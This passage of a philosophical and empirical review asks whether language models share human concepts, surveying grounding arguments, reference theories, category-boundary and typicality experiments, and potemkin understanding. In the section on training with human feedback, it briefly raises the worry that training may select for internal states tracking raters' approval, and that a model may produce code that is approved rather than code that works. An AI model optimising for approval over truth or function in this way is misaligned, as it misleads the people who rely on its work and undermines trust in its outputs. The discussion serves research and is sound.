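Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intentions, which are usually about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn how expressions relate to intentions, because its training data contains only the expressions.

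Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but over time it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only send back a phrase that worked before, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When the islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

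Current chatbots give far better advice about bears, so the story is no longer a good guide to how models will behave. It also doesn't cover chatbots that developers train on human ratings or pictures as well as text, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Their argument of principle is harder to dismiss, but the absence of intentions from the data doesn't by itself show that a learner can't recover them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people worked out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements without measuring gravity itself. Gravity had produced those movements, just as human thought produces text.

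Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a stronger version of the case against. Their first premise is that words mean something definite on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and beliefs. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and will naturally think she means that, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of sounds or marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

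The intention can be unconscious, as long as Sita has a concept of the animal, separate from her concept of the sports equipment, that explains why she says the word. The second premise is that language models have nothing comparable. They are trained to predict tokens, which often don't correspond to meaningful units, so any beliefs they have are about which tokens follow which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's answer to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. The trail's meaning comes from the reader, who may even learn something by treating it as meaningful.

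One of their reasons for the second premise is mistaken. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. This is true only before attention separates the two senses. After that, the model has a different state for each sense, and these states affect what it writes next. That is quite close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They could still object that nothing makes one of these states about an animal rather than about more tokens. Three groups of philosophers and scientists have tried to explain what could make such a state about an animal.

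### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. They deny that a concept needs a connection to objects to be meaningful. Their example is the postage stamp. A typical stamp is a small piece of paper, but people can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps in advance. They all count as stamps, roughly, because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

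The argument for language models also assumes that text contains a great deal of information about these relations, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has therefore learned part of what "stamp" means. On this view, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like but knows other things about coconuts, just as people knew a lot about water before anyone discovered that it was H2O. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models' concepts fully match people's, and they note that models trained on pictures as well as text agree with human judgments better than models trained on text alone.

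The main objection is that a pattern of relations never determines what it is a pattern of, even for a word like "and". In logic, "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with its output on only when both inputs are on, without expressing a thought about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make an exception for logical words, whose meaning may be nothing more than their role, but agree that structure isn't enough for words such as "red" or "rash". Some mapping can easily be found between any two sets of things, and many different networks of concepts could each be coherent, so something must connect at least part of the network to the actual world.

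Conceptual role theory also faces the problem of the ornithologist and the six-year-old, who would have different concepts of a bird because their beliefs differ. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that sameness comes in degrees. This reply is reasonable and fits the aims of conceptual alignment well, but it leaves open which relations matter most. A system could match people on which words go together and still draw different inferences from them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theorists have traditionally cared about inferences and about how concepts combine. A match in word similarities alone is therefore weak evidence of a shared role.

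### Borrowing concepts from other people

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge thought that the content of a person's concepts depends partly on the community around them, a view called social externalism. Putnam pointed out that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. Still, if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" must refer to beeches. Burge described someone who suspects that the arthritis in their joints has spread to their thigh. They are mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints, but they can be mistaken about arthritis only if they are thinking about arthritis.

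Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the same idea to answer the grounding problem. In one example, Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but his use of the name traces back through other speakers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history. If a model counts as a member of the language community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, and its lack of experience no more prevents this than Luke's does.

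They do not claim to have shown that models are members of the community, but their closing example is meant to make it plausible. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and lets him send messages. In time he learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy had joined the community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber. The example is persuasive that such isolation does not prevent words from referring, but a critic can say that we take Izzy to mean what he writes because he is a human being who wants to get out.

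Hattiangadi and Schoubye make essentially this criticism. They cite Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, who held that a person borrows a name only by intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that an intention like this may be necessary. They think it would have to be very slight, since young children have it, and they leave open whether models do.

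Butlin's version is easier to test. He describes deference as a disposition to change one's use of a word to match experts' use. Suppose the medical chatbot calls a marker drawing a "tattoo" and the patient corrects it. If it then stops using the word for such drawings, it is deferring in this sense. Butlin also answers the view that missing experience rules out sharing concepts such as "red" by citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but learned English, earned a degree and became an author. Keller could still feel and smell things, so her case shows only that someone can do without a large part of the usual experience.

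Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against one variant of the view, on which a model's words inherit meaning much as a photocopy of a book does. They imagine a community whose language, English*, looks exactly like English but means something very different. A model trained on English* writing would be trained on the same strings as a model trained on English, so it would learn the same internal numbers and give the same answers. They conclude that the model is not responding to meaning at all.

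But something similar is true of people. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is not H2O but a different substance that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, an English speaker and her counterpart there would have noticed no difference, yet each one's word "water" referred to the liquid on her own planet. If being unable to detect the difference deprived a model's words of reference, it would deprive theirs too. The English* argument does show how completely a text-only model depends on others, whereas a person who moved to the English* community would soon notice that people there used "rabbit" for something else. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts this dependence and treats any reference that models have as derived from what people do in the world.

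Even if externalism is correct, it makes concepts so easy to share that sharing one guarantees very little. Luke shares the concept of Peano with historians of mathematics while knowing nothing true about him. A self-driving car might likewise refer to pedestrians, thanks to the people who labeled its training data, and still fail to recognize one who is pushing a bicycle. People who want conceptual alignment for safety need the car to tell correctly what is and isn't a pedestrian, and shared reference doesn't ensure that.

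### Reference from a history of training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection to the world in the way developers train a system. They separate five meanings of "grounding". A representation may be linked to the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to what speakers establish in conversation, or to a store of knowledge. Only a link to the world, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem in Harnad's dictionary example, because the other four connect representations to more representations.

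Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking words to sensory data is not enough for referential grounding, the connection between a word and what it refers to. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network's words would have rich links to sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text. For the same reason, they argue that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is a worse candidate for referential grounding than a chatbot trained only on text and human feedback.

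They propose two requirements, based on standard theories of how brain states represent things. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must exist or persist because carrying that information was useful. For example, certain neurons at the back of the brain fire when an edge is in view. Evolution favored them because they did this, so their function is to detect edges. When one fires without an edge, it has made an error. Smoke also carries information about fire, but doing so isn't its function, so it can't be wrong.

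Language models meet the information requirement indirectly, since people who have dealt with the world wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most of us know about enriched uranium, which we have never encountered. Critics reply that people can learn about uranium from words only because they have learned other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", through experience, whereas a text-only model has no such starting point. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference, but they don't think it prevents reference, because their theory requires only that a chain to the world exists.

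For usefulness, they rely mainly on training with human feedback. Raters compare a model's answers and prefer the truthful ones, and developers then adjust the model to produce more like them. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, so an internal state that carries information about uranium can help the model answer correctly. If the state survives training for that reason, it has acquired the function of carrying that information. They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in a few domains. A model trained on records of Othello games developed an internal picture of the board, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves.

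The weakest step in this argument is from raters' judgments to the world. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so training might select for states that track what raters will approve of. Dragan's worry about code that gets approved instead of code that works is a practical version of this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that a state can keep its function despite frequent errors, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. But this doesn't settle whether the state's function is to track the world or raters' approval. Philosophers have argued for decades over the same kind of question about whether a frog's visual system represents flies or just small dark moving things.

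A different objection, from a comment below the blog post, is that engineers also tune industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behavior, and nobody thinks those controllers understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree, because they claim only that a system's states refer. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Butlin's recombination condition partly answers this. A controller may represent temperature, but it can't combine temperature with anything else it represents to form a new thought, so it has no concept of temperature. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but argues they have not solved the problem.

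### Quine's rabbit

All these accounts assume that there is a fact about what a word refers to. W. V. O. Quine doubted this. He imagined a linguist who visits people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit appears, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The speaker would agree to "gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of these it meant, so pointing at more rabbits can't show which one is meant. The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the linguist must first translate "the same as", and someone who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "part of the same animal as" and explain the same answers. Quine concluded that reference is indeterminate.

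*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) applies the argument to the image classifier that used "wolf" for snow. The classifier's case is a more ordinary kind of uncertainty, because a picture of a wolf on grass would resolve it, while no picture could show a rabbit without its parts.

Quine's own alternatives arise just as much between two people who grew up on the same street, so the argument gives no reason to think that agreement between people and machines is less determinate in principle than agreement between people. Looking inside the machine would not remove the indeterminacy, because an internal state that is active for rabbits, like a neuron that is, is also active for rabbit parts. The evidence of shared structure that Rane and colleagues ask for could therefore rule out only alternatives of the wolf-and-snow kind.

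In practice, people do have an advantage in understanding one another. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts that Quine eventually explained this advantage by evolution. People have inherited similar standards of which things look alike, and these standards fit regularities in their surroundings. A child who hears "rabbit" is therefore likely to make the same guess about its meaning as everyone else. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows mathematically that learners who rank possible meanings by plausibility can learn words even when infinitely many meanings fit each occasion.

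A machine's ranking of features comes from its design and training data, and the wolf classifier ranked snow high. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's internal states are about the world but divide it up in "alien" ways that don't match human concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen note that a model learns from many language communities at once, which may make it less determinate what its words refer to, although they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. A user therefore has less reason to assume agreement with a machine than with a neighbor, and tests have to provide some of the evidence of agreement that a common evolutionary history provides between people.

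### Butlin's conditions and current systems

Butlin denied that GPT-3 had the concepts needed to understand language because it was trained only to continue text. Developers of current chatbots start with the same kind of training, then reward models for accurate answers and for solving problems. They also use the resulting models as agents that write and run programs or operate other software. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models are trained on a combination of images, language and records of a robot's movements, so some of their internal states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended.

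Butlin expected GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions because they are common in text, and he took this as a reason to treat a model's knowledge as knowledge about sentences. That reason is weaker when developers reward the model for accuracy, because they are then rewarding it for not repeating common claims that are false. A state that helps the model do this has a function that depends on the facts.

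The extra training can give a state a new function if it preserves that state for a different reason, even if the model first formed the state to predict text. Similarly, feathers probably evolved before flight, but natural selection then kept and modified them because they helped birds fly, and flight is now one of their functions.

Whether a model has the same concept as people has to be judged one concept at a time. Training an agent on whether its programs pass their tests gives it functions that concern programs, but does little to give it functions that concern skin. If a developer also trains the model to answer medical questions accurately, it becomes much more plausible that the model has a concept of a rash. The case is clearest when success in training depends on what actually happens, such as whether a program crashes or a robot drops a cup, because the model is then less likely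 to be tracking raters' opinions.

Current models also appear to meet the recombination condition, at least in what they write. They can discuss green skin and red plants without having encountered either, and an agent looking for the fault in a program forms a guess, tests it and tries another. This looks like the stronger ability that Camp describes. But strictly, the condition applies to the representations behind the sentences, so the claim that models meet it needs support from studies of what happens inside them.

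With agents, it is less clear what has the concept. Many agents combine one or more language models with stored notes, search tools and programs that the models can run. If an agent keeps a patient's history in a file and consults it before suggesting a diagnosis, the relevant representation may belong to the whole agent rather than to any model in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as an open question. Someone who tests the model without its files may therefore be testing only part of the system that has the concept.

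The table applies each position to the concept of a rash.

| Position | What counts as having the same concept as a person | Does a current chatbot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Real understanding, which running a program cannot produce | No |
| Bender and Koller | Knowing how "rash" connects to things and intentions outside language | Not from text alone |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Having an internal concept of rashes that explains one's use of the word | No |
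| Piantadosi and Hill | Relating rashes to skin, itching and illness much as people do | To some degree |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Belonging to a community whose word "rash" traces back to rashes (for shared reference) | Yes, if it counts as a member |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Having a state that training preserved because it carries information about rashes (for shared reference) | Probably, if training rewarded accurate answers about them |
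| Butlin | Having a freely recombinable representation whose function concerns rashes, with the same reference as the public word | Probably, if its training included medical tasks |

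## Where a concept's boundaries fall

A chatbot's word "rash" can refer to rashes even if the chatbot counts the wrong marks on the skin as rashes. Researchers test whether a model draws a concept's boundary where people do by comparing extensions, the sets of things that the model and people apply the concept to. They ask people what belongs in certain categories, ask the model the same questions and measure how well the answers match.

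Much of the human data comes from psychology experiments of the 1970s on either category membership or typicality. McCloskey and Glucksberg tested membership in *Natural categories* (1978) by having 30 students say yes or no to whether the first item belonged to the second in 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit or bookends and furniture. Eleanor Rosch measured typicality by asking 209 English speakers to rate how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) turned Rosch's ratings into a test for models that can only continue a text. The test compares the probability a model assigns to the word "bird" after a phrase about robins and after a phrase about penguins. Typicality tests usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the items in the same order as people and about 0 if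 the two orders are unrelated.

The more typical an item seems, the more likely people are to accept it as a member of a category. But Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* found systematic exceptions, partly because people's typicality ratings also depend on how familiar an item is. A model could therefore put the boundary of "bird" in the right place and still misjudge which birds are typical, so researchers need to test both.

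### Is an olive a vehicle?

A model that says a car is a vehicle may only be repeating its training text, which is full of phrases like "cars and other vehicles". So in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) asked questions such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" Hardly anyone has written down the answer, so a model has to work it out from what it has learned about olives and vehicles. People can answer immediately, and they assume that others can too.

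The items came from a classic study, *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975), which used 20 members of each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each list runs from the best example of the category to the worst. Chair comes first and telephone last in the furniture list, and olive comes last in the fruit list. Rosch and Mervis had 400 students write down attributes of these items, and found that the most typical items shared the most attributes with the rest of their category. Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. A model therefore can't find the boundary of "vehicle" by learning a short list of features that all vehicles have.

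Rane and colleagues asked AI systems and people whether each of 120 items belonged to each of six categories. Of the resulting 720 questions, 600 paired an item with a category other than the one it was listed under.

Unlike people, the models treated "words" as belonging to categories such as vehicles and clothing, classified several of the vegetables as fruit, and counted items from other categories as weapons.

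Some of these answers are easier to defend than others. Pumpkins and eggplants are on the vegetable list, but botanists class them as fruits, so a model that calls them fruit may be using a different concept from most shoppers without being wrong about pumpkins. That defense would not work for a model that called a carrot a fruit. "Words" is an odd item to find on the weapon list, just ahead of "foot" and "screwdriver", because a word can be a weapon only figuratively. People also speak of words as vehicles for ideas, so a model might have taken the question about vehicles figuratively too, though it is hard to think of any ordinary sense in which words are clothing. The weapon list is also broad, and anyone who accepts a screwdriver as a weapon could reasonably accept a heavy lamp. But the people in the study answered the same questions and put the boundaries elsewhere.

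Rane and colleagues also report that these mismatches led to problematic behavior in later tasks, with implications for safety. For example, a company might tell an AI system to block sales of weapons on its website. A system whose concept of a weapon is too broad would block lamps, and one whose concept is too narrow would allow things the company meant to ban.

Wrong answers to implausible questions are more informative than right ones, because a model could correctly deny that an olive is a vehicle just because the two words seldom appear together. Even very small models do fairly well on such questions. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 16,903 questions of the form "Is it true that a koala is a type of vehicle?" The right answer was no for 14,863 of them, so a model that always said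 no would have been right 88 percent of the time. They therefore used a score that gives equal weight to performance on the "yes" and "no" questions. Always answering no scores 46.7 out of 100, and the two models scored 78.5 and 88.5. The larger model has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is tiny by current standards.

### Looking for categories in a model's vectors

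Researchers can also look for a concept's boundary in the vectors a model uses to represent words, without asking the model anything. For *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized three sets of human judgments: 48 items in eight categories from a 1973 study by Rosch, 552 items in ten categories from her 1975 study, and 449 items in 18 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg. They then extracted vectors for these items from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

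Shani and colleagues looked for categories using k-means, a standard procedure that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, each as tightly packed as possible. They set the number of groups to the number of human categories and measured how well the two sortings matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The models averaged about 0.55 when each was scored on its best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding the scores of models a hundred times its size.

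Shani and colleagues conclude that models' category boundaries broadly match people's. The scores they report for the input layer, where a word's vector does not yet reflect its context, are hard to reconcile. They give an average of about 0.45, but their detailed table lists scores between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models do better than chance, but it is less clear by how much.

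To test typicality, Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. The match with human ratings was weak. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the correlations on the three datasets were between 0.12 and 0.16. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, had higher correlations, between 0.35 and 0.44.

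Models may still give good typicality ratings when asked for them. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. A model does a great deal of computation between reading a word and producing an answer, so it could rate a robin as a typical bird even if its vectors for "robin" and "bird" are not close together. The finding by Shani and colleagues is therefore evidence about how models store word meanings, not about the ratings they would give.

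### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues also wanted to know why people's categories look the way they do. They start from the idea that any set of categories is a compromise. A few large categories are easy to keep track of but lump together things that differ, while many small ones preserve the differences at the cost of more to remember. They score a set of categories with the formula

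L = I + β × D

Here I measures how complex the categories are, and D measures how much the members of each category differ from one another. A lower L means a more efficient compromise. The weight β sets how much D counts, and Shani and colleagues use β = 1 in their main comparison. If there are n items, and category c contains n_c of them, then

I = log₂ n − (1/n) × Σ n_c log₂ n_c

where the sum runs over the categories. I is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's category gives about which item it is. It is zero if everything is in one category and largest if every item has a category to itself. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its category:

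D = (1/n) × Σ ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

e_i is the vector for item i, ē_c is the average vector for that item's category, and the sum runs over all items.

To see how the formula works, suppose each vector is a single number: 0 for robin, 1 for sparrow, 5 for car and 6 for truck.

| Categories | I | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Robin and sparrow; car and truck | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
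| Robin and car; sparrow and truck | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Each item alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sorting the items into birds and vehicles gives the lowest (best) score. Pairing the robin with the car is just as simple but scores much worse, because the members of each pair are far apart.

When Shani and colleagues applied the formula to the real data, the k-means clusters of the models' vectors always scored lower than the human categories. They conclude that models compress more than people do, and suggest that people's less efficient categories preserve distinctions that help with flexible reasoning.

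The comparison favors the models' groups because k-means is designed to minimize D, whereas people didn't form the category "furniture" to minimize distances between vectors. D also measures only how tightly packed a category is, which captures little of its meaning. The idea that human categories are better for reasoning comes from earlier psychology, and this experiment doesn't test it. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

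### Kinds of dog in Italian

Most of this research is in English and concerns broad categories such as "furniture". Shani and colleagues translated their items into four other languages, including Italian, and found the same weak match on typicality. Pedrotti and colleagues collected new data from Italians on narrower categories, such as kinds of dog or fir tree.

In one study, 365 Italian speakers each listed as many kinds as they could of 15 or 16 everyday things, drawn from a set of 187. Eight openly available models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, did the same task. To compare the lists, the researchers ranked each answer by how readily people produced it, based on how many people gave it and how early. The best model on this test, Nemo-12B, shared only 24 percent of people's top five answers on average. It did better on dogs. The Italians' top five were labrador, German shepherd,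 dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever, and the model had three of these, plus beagle and Siberian husky.

Leaving out a dachshund is hardly a mistake about dogs, but other answers were worse. Even for the most reliable model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, 18 percent of the names it produced never appeared in a huge collection of Italian web pages. Some, such as "red California fir", followed the pattern of a real name but matched no actual tree. Models also listed the calf as a kind of leg, and included among the body parts *piede di porco*, which is Italian for "crowbar" but literally means "pig's foot". Here the models seem to have followed the form of the words rather than the concept.

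The models were much better at recognizing categories than at listing their members. Given up to ten kinds of something, they picked the right one of 187 everyday concepts between 84 and 98 percent of the time. They picked the right one of 12 broader categories, such as plants or vehicles, only 38 to 64 percent of the time, possibly because the name of a kind often includes the narrower concept. The Italian for "Christmas tree" contains the word for "fir" but not the word for "plant", so a model can answer the narrower question by matching words.

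In a typicality test, the models had to distinguish the answer people gave most readily from the one they gave least readily, where guessing would be right half the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did best overall. It was right 59 percent of the time when people gave the two answers almost equally readily, and 70 percent when they gave one much more readily than the other. This difference makes sense, because the typical member should be harder to identify when people barely distinguish the two themselves.

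The 24 percent overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much answers from two groups of Italians would overlap. People's lists also depend on how the answers are ranked. Ranking answers by how many people gave them usually produced the same top answer as ranking them by how readily people gave them, but the two methods produced the same top five in the same order only about 14 percent of the time.

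### What counts as an error when people disagree

Tomatoes appear on two of Rosch and Mervis's lists, as the 19th best example of a fruit and the 12th best example of a vegetable. Botanists and many ordinary people classify a tomato as a fruit, but many other people don't, so it would be arbitrary to count either answer from a model as an error.

To deal with this, researchers can work out a human ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another on the same test. Suppose 60 percent of people say that a tomato is a fruit. The chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is

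0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

More generally, if a share p of people say yes, the ceiling for that question is p² + (1 − p)². The ceiling for the test is the average of the ceilings for all its questions. A model that agrees with people 60 percent of the time about tomatoes is doing as well as possible, but the same figure for olives and vehicles would be very poor.

A model can beat this ceiling. A model that classifies a tomato as a fruit agrees with 60 percent of people, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52 percent of the time, because the model always gives the majority answer and a random person often doesn't. A score above the ceiling therefore shows that the model predicts the majority well, not that it understands tomatoes better than people do.

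The ceiling varies widely between items. On some of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, only 2 percent of answers went against the majority, which makes the ceiling about 96 percent. On others, 47 percent did, and the ceiling is barely above 50 percent. The students disagreed mostly about items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture. They agreed about very typical members and about unrelated pairs such as cucumber and furniture.

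A major advantage of asking about implausible members is that people rarely disagree about them. Nearly everyone agrees that an olive isn't a vehicle, so a model that classifies it as one can't be reflecting a minority view. This advantage disappears when the supposedly mismatched pair is actually related, as with pumpkins and fruit. Researchers then have to decide whether to use the cook's concept or the botanist's as the standard.

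Typicality ratings need a different calculation. A researcher can randomly split the people who gave ratings into two halves, average the ratings in each half, and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Averages from half the people are less reliable than averages from the full group, so a standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), estimates how well two groups of the full size would agree. If the halves correlate at 0.8, the corrected figure is about 0.89, and a model whose ratings correlate with people's averages at 0.62 falls well short. If the halves correlate at only 0.45, the corrected figure is 0.62, and the same model matches people as well as another group of people would.

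*Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) separates disagreement between people from uncertainty within one person. When the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls, they named the typical ones consistently but disagreed about the shapes in between. The students who changed their answers when McCloskey and Glucksberg asked again were uncertain themselves. The distinction affects how to interpret a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent when asked whether a tomato is a fruit. That probability might match a population in which 60 percent of people are sure that it is and the rest are sure that it isn't, so nobody is undecided.

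The human ceiling on a test can also be low for reasons unrelated to concepts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test in which 150 people sorted pictures into 18 invented classes with names like "gix" and "gip". The most common answer was the intended one 63 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. People kept confusing gixes with gips because they found it hard to see whether an edge was clean or fuzzy, which the models could detect easily. As the paper notes, someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

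### Whether the wording is to blame

A model's odd answers might come from the question and not from its concepts. For example, the model might have a habit of saying yes. It would then do very well on questions about real members of a category and badly on questions about things that don't belong, and its concepts would seem far too broad. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) guards against this in a test with pictures. The questions ask whether various things are in each picture, including several that are not, some of them closely related to the right answer. A model gets credit for a category only if it answers all 20 questions about it correctly, across five pictures. A model that guessed would do this about once in a million attempts.

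The exact phrasing of a question may matter too. "Is a word a vehicle?" leaves more room for a figurative answer than "Is a word a type of vehicle?" "Is a lamp a weapon?" could be about whether lamps are made to hurt people or only about whether someone could use one that way. A researcher could ask each question in several forms and see which of the strange answers stay the same.

People show such effects too. In *Words do not just label concepts*, Rissman and Lupyan (2024) asked English speakers to list members of a category after seeing its name, a few examples or a definition. Those who saw the name "animals" gave more typical answers than those who saw the definition "living creatures that roam the Earth".

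Models seem to be more sensitive than people to how a researcher asks about a concept. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a study that used several tasks to work out how people and models organize everyday concepts. The structure of people's concepts stayed much the same across tasks, while the structure of models' concepts varied much more. Asking people and models the same questions, as Rane and colleagues did, therefore doesn't completely rule out wording as an explanation for differences in their answers, since the same phrasing could mislead a model but not a person.

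If a model said that words are vehicles when asked one way and denied it when asked another, that would count against the idea that its concept of a vehicle is simply too broad. The inconsistency would still be a problem for anyone relying on the model, because they couldn't know which phrasing would get the answer a person would give.

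## Defining a concept and applying it

A teacher can test whether a student understands what a haiku is by asking for a definition, because a student who can say that it is a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables can usually recognize one too. Language models also give good definitions, but it is less clear what this shows about how well they understand the concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) worked out when one can infer understanding from good definitions and tried to measure how often that inference fails. They call the failure potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

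### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for telling valid examples from invalid ones. They write X for the set of all pieces of text relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to every text that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

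No teacher could check a student's answer on every text in X, but a short exam works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which leads to predictable mistakes. Someone who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person who has understood the concept would answer correctly. Formally, S is a keystone if any f in F_h that agrees with f* on everything in S must be f* itself, and no proper subset of S is enough.

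Suppose some people know that a haiku's three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, others believe the pattern is 5-8-5, and the rest call any three-line poem a haiku. The table shows whether each group would call each of three poems a haiku, along with an imaginary model's answers.

| Poem | Knows 5-7-5 | Believes 5-8-5 | Accepts any three lines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
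| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5-6-5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only people who know the pattern reject the 5-8-5 poem, so that question is a keystone by itself. The model also rejects this poem but accepts the 5-6-5 poem, perhaps because its rule allows any line of up to seven syllables. The model therefore has potemkin understanding. The question about the 5-6-5 poem is a potemkin, a question that a model gets wrong despite passing the keystone.

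This model fails a different exam, which consists of the questions about the 5-7-5 and 5-6-5 poems. Neither question is a keystone by itself, because some people with the wrong idea would answer it correctly, but the two together are a keystone. Two exams that work equally well for people can therefore give different results for the same model.

If F_l = F_h, models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do, so any exam that works for people also works for models. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would still work if models had only some of the misunderstandings people have, or if they had new ones that the exam happened to detect. A single potemkin proves that some model has an interpretation no person has.

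Even if it has potemkins, a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of questions from Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, should still get about 95 percent on other questions from the same source. But its score may not predict how well it does on other tasks, which are usually the ones that matter to users.

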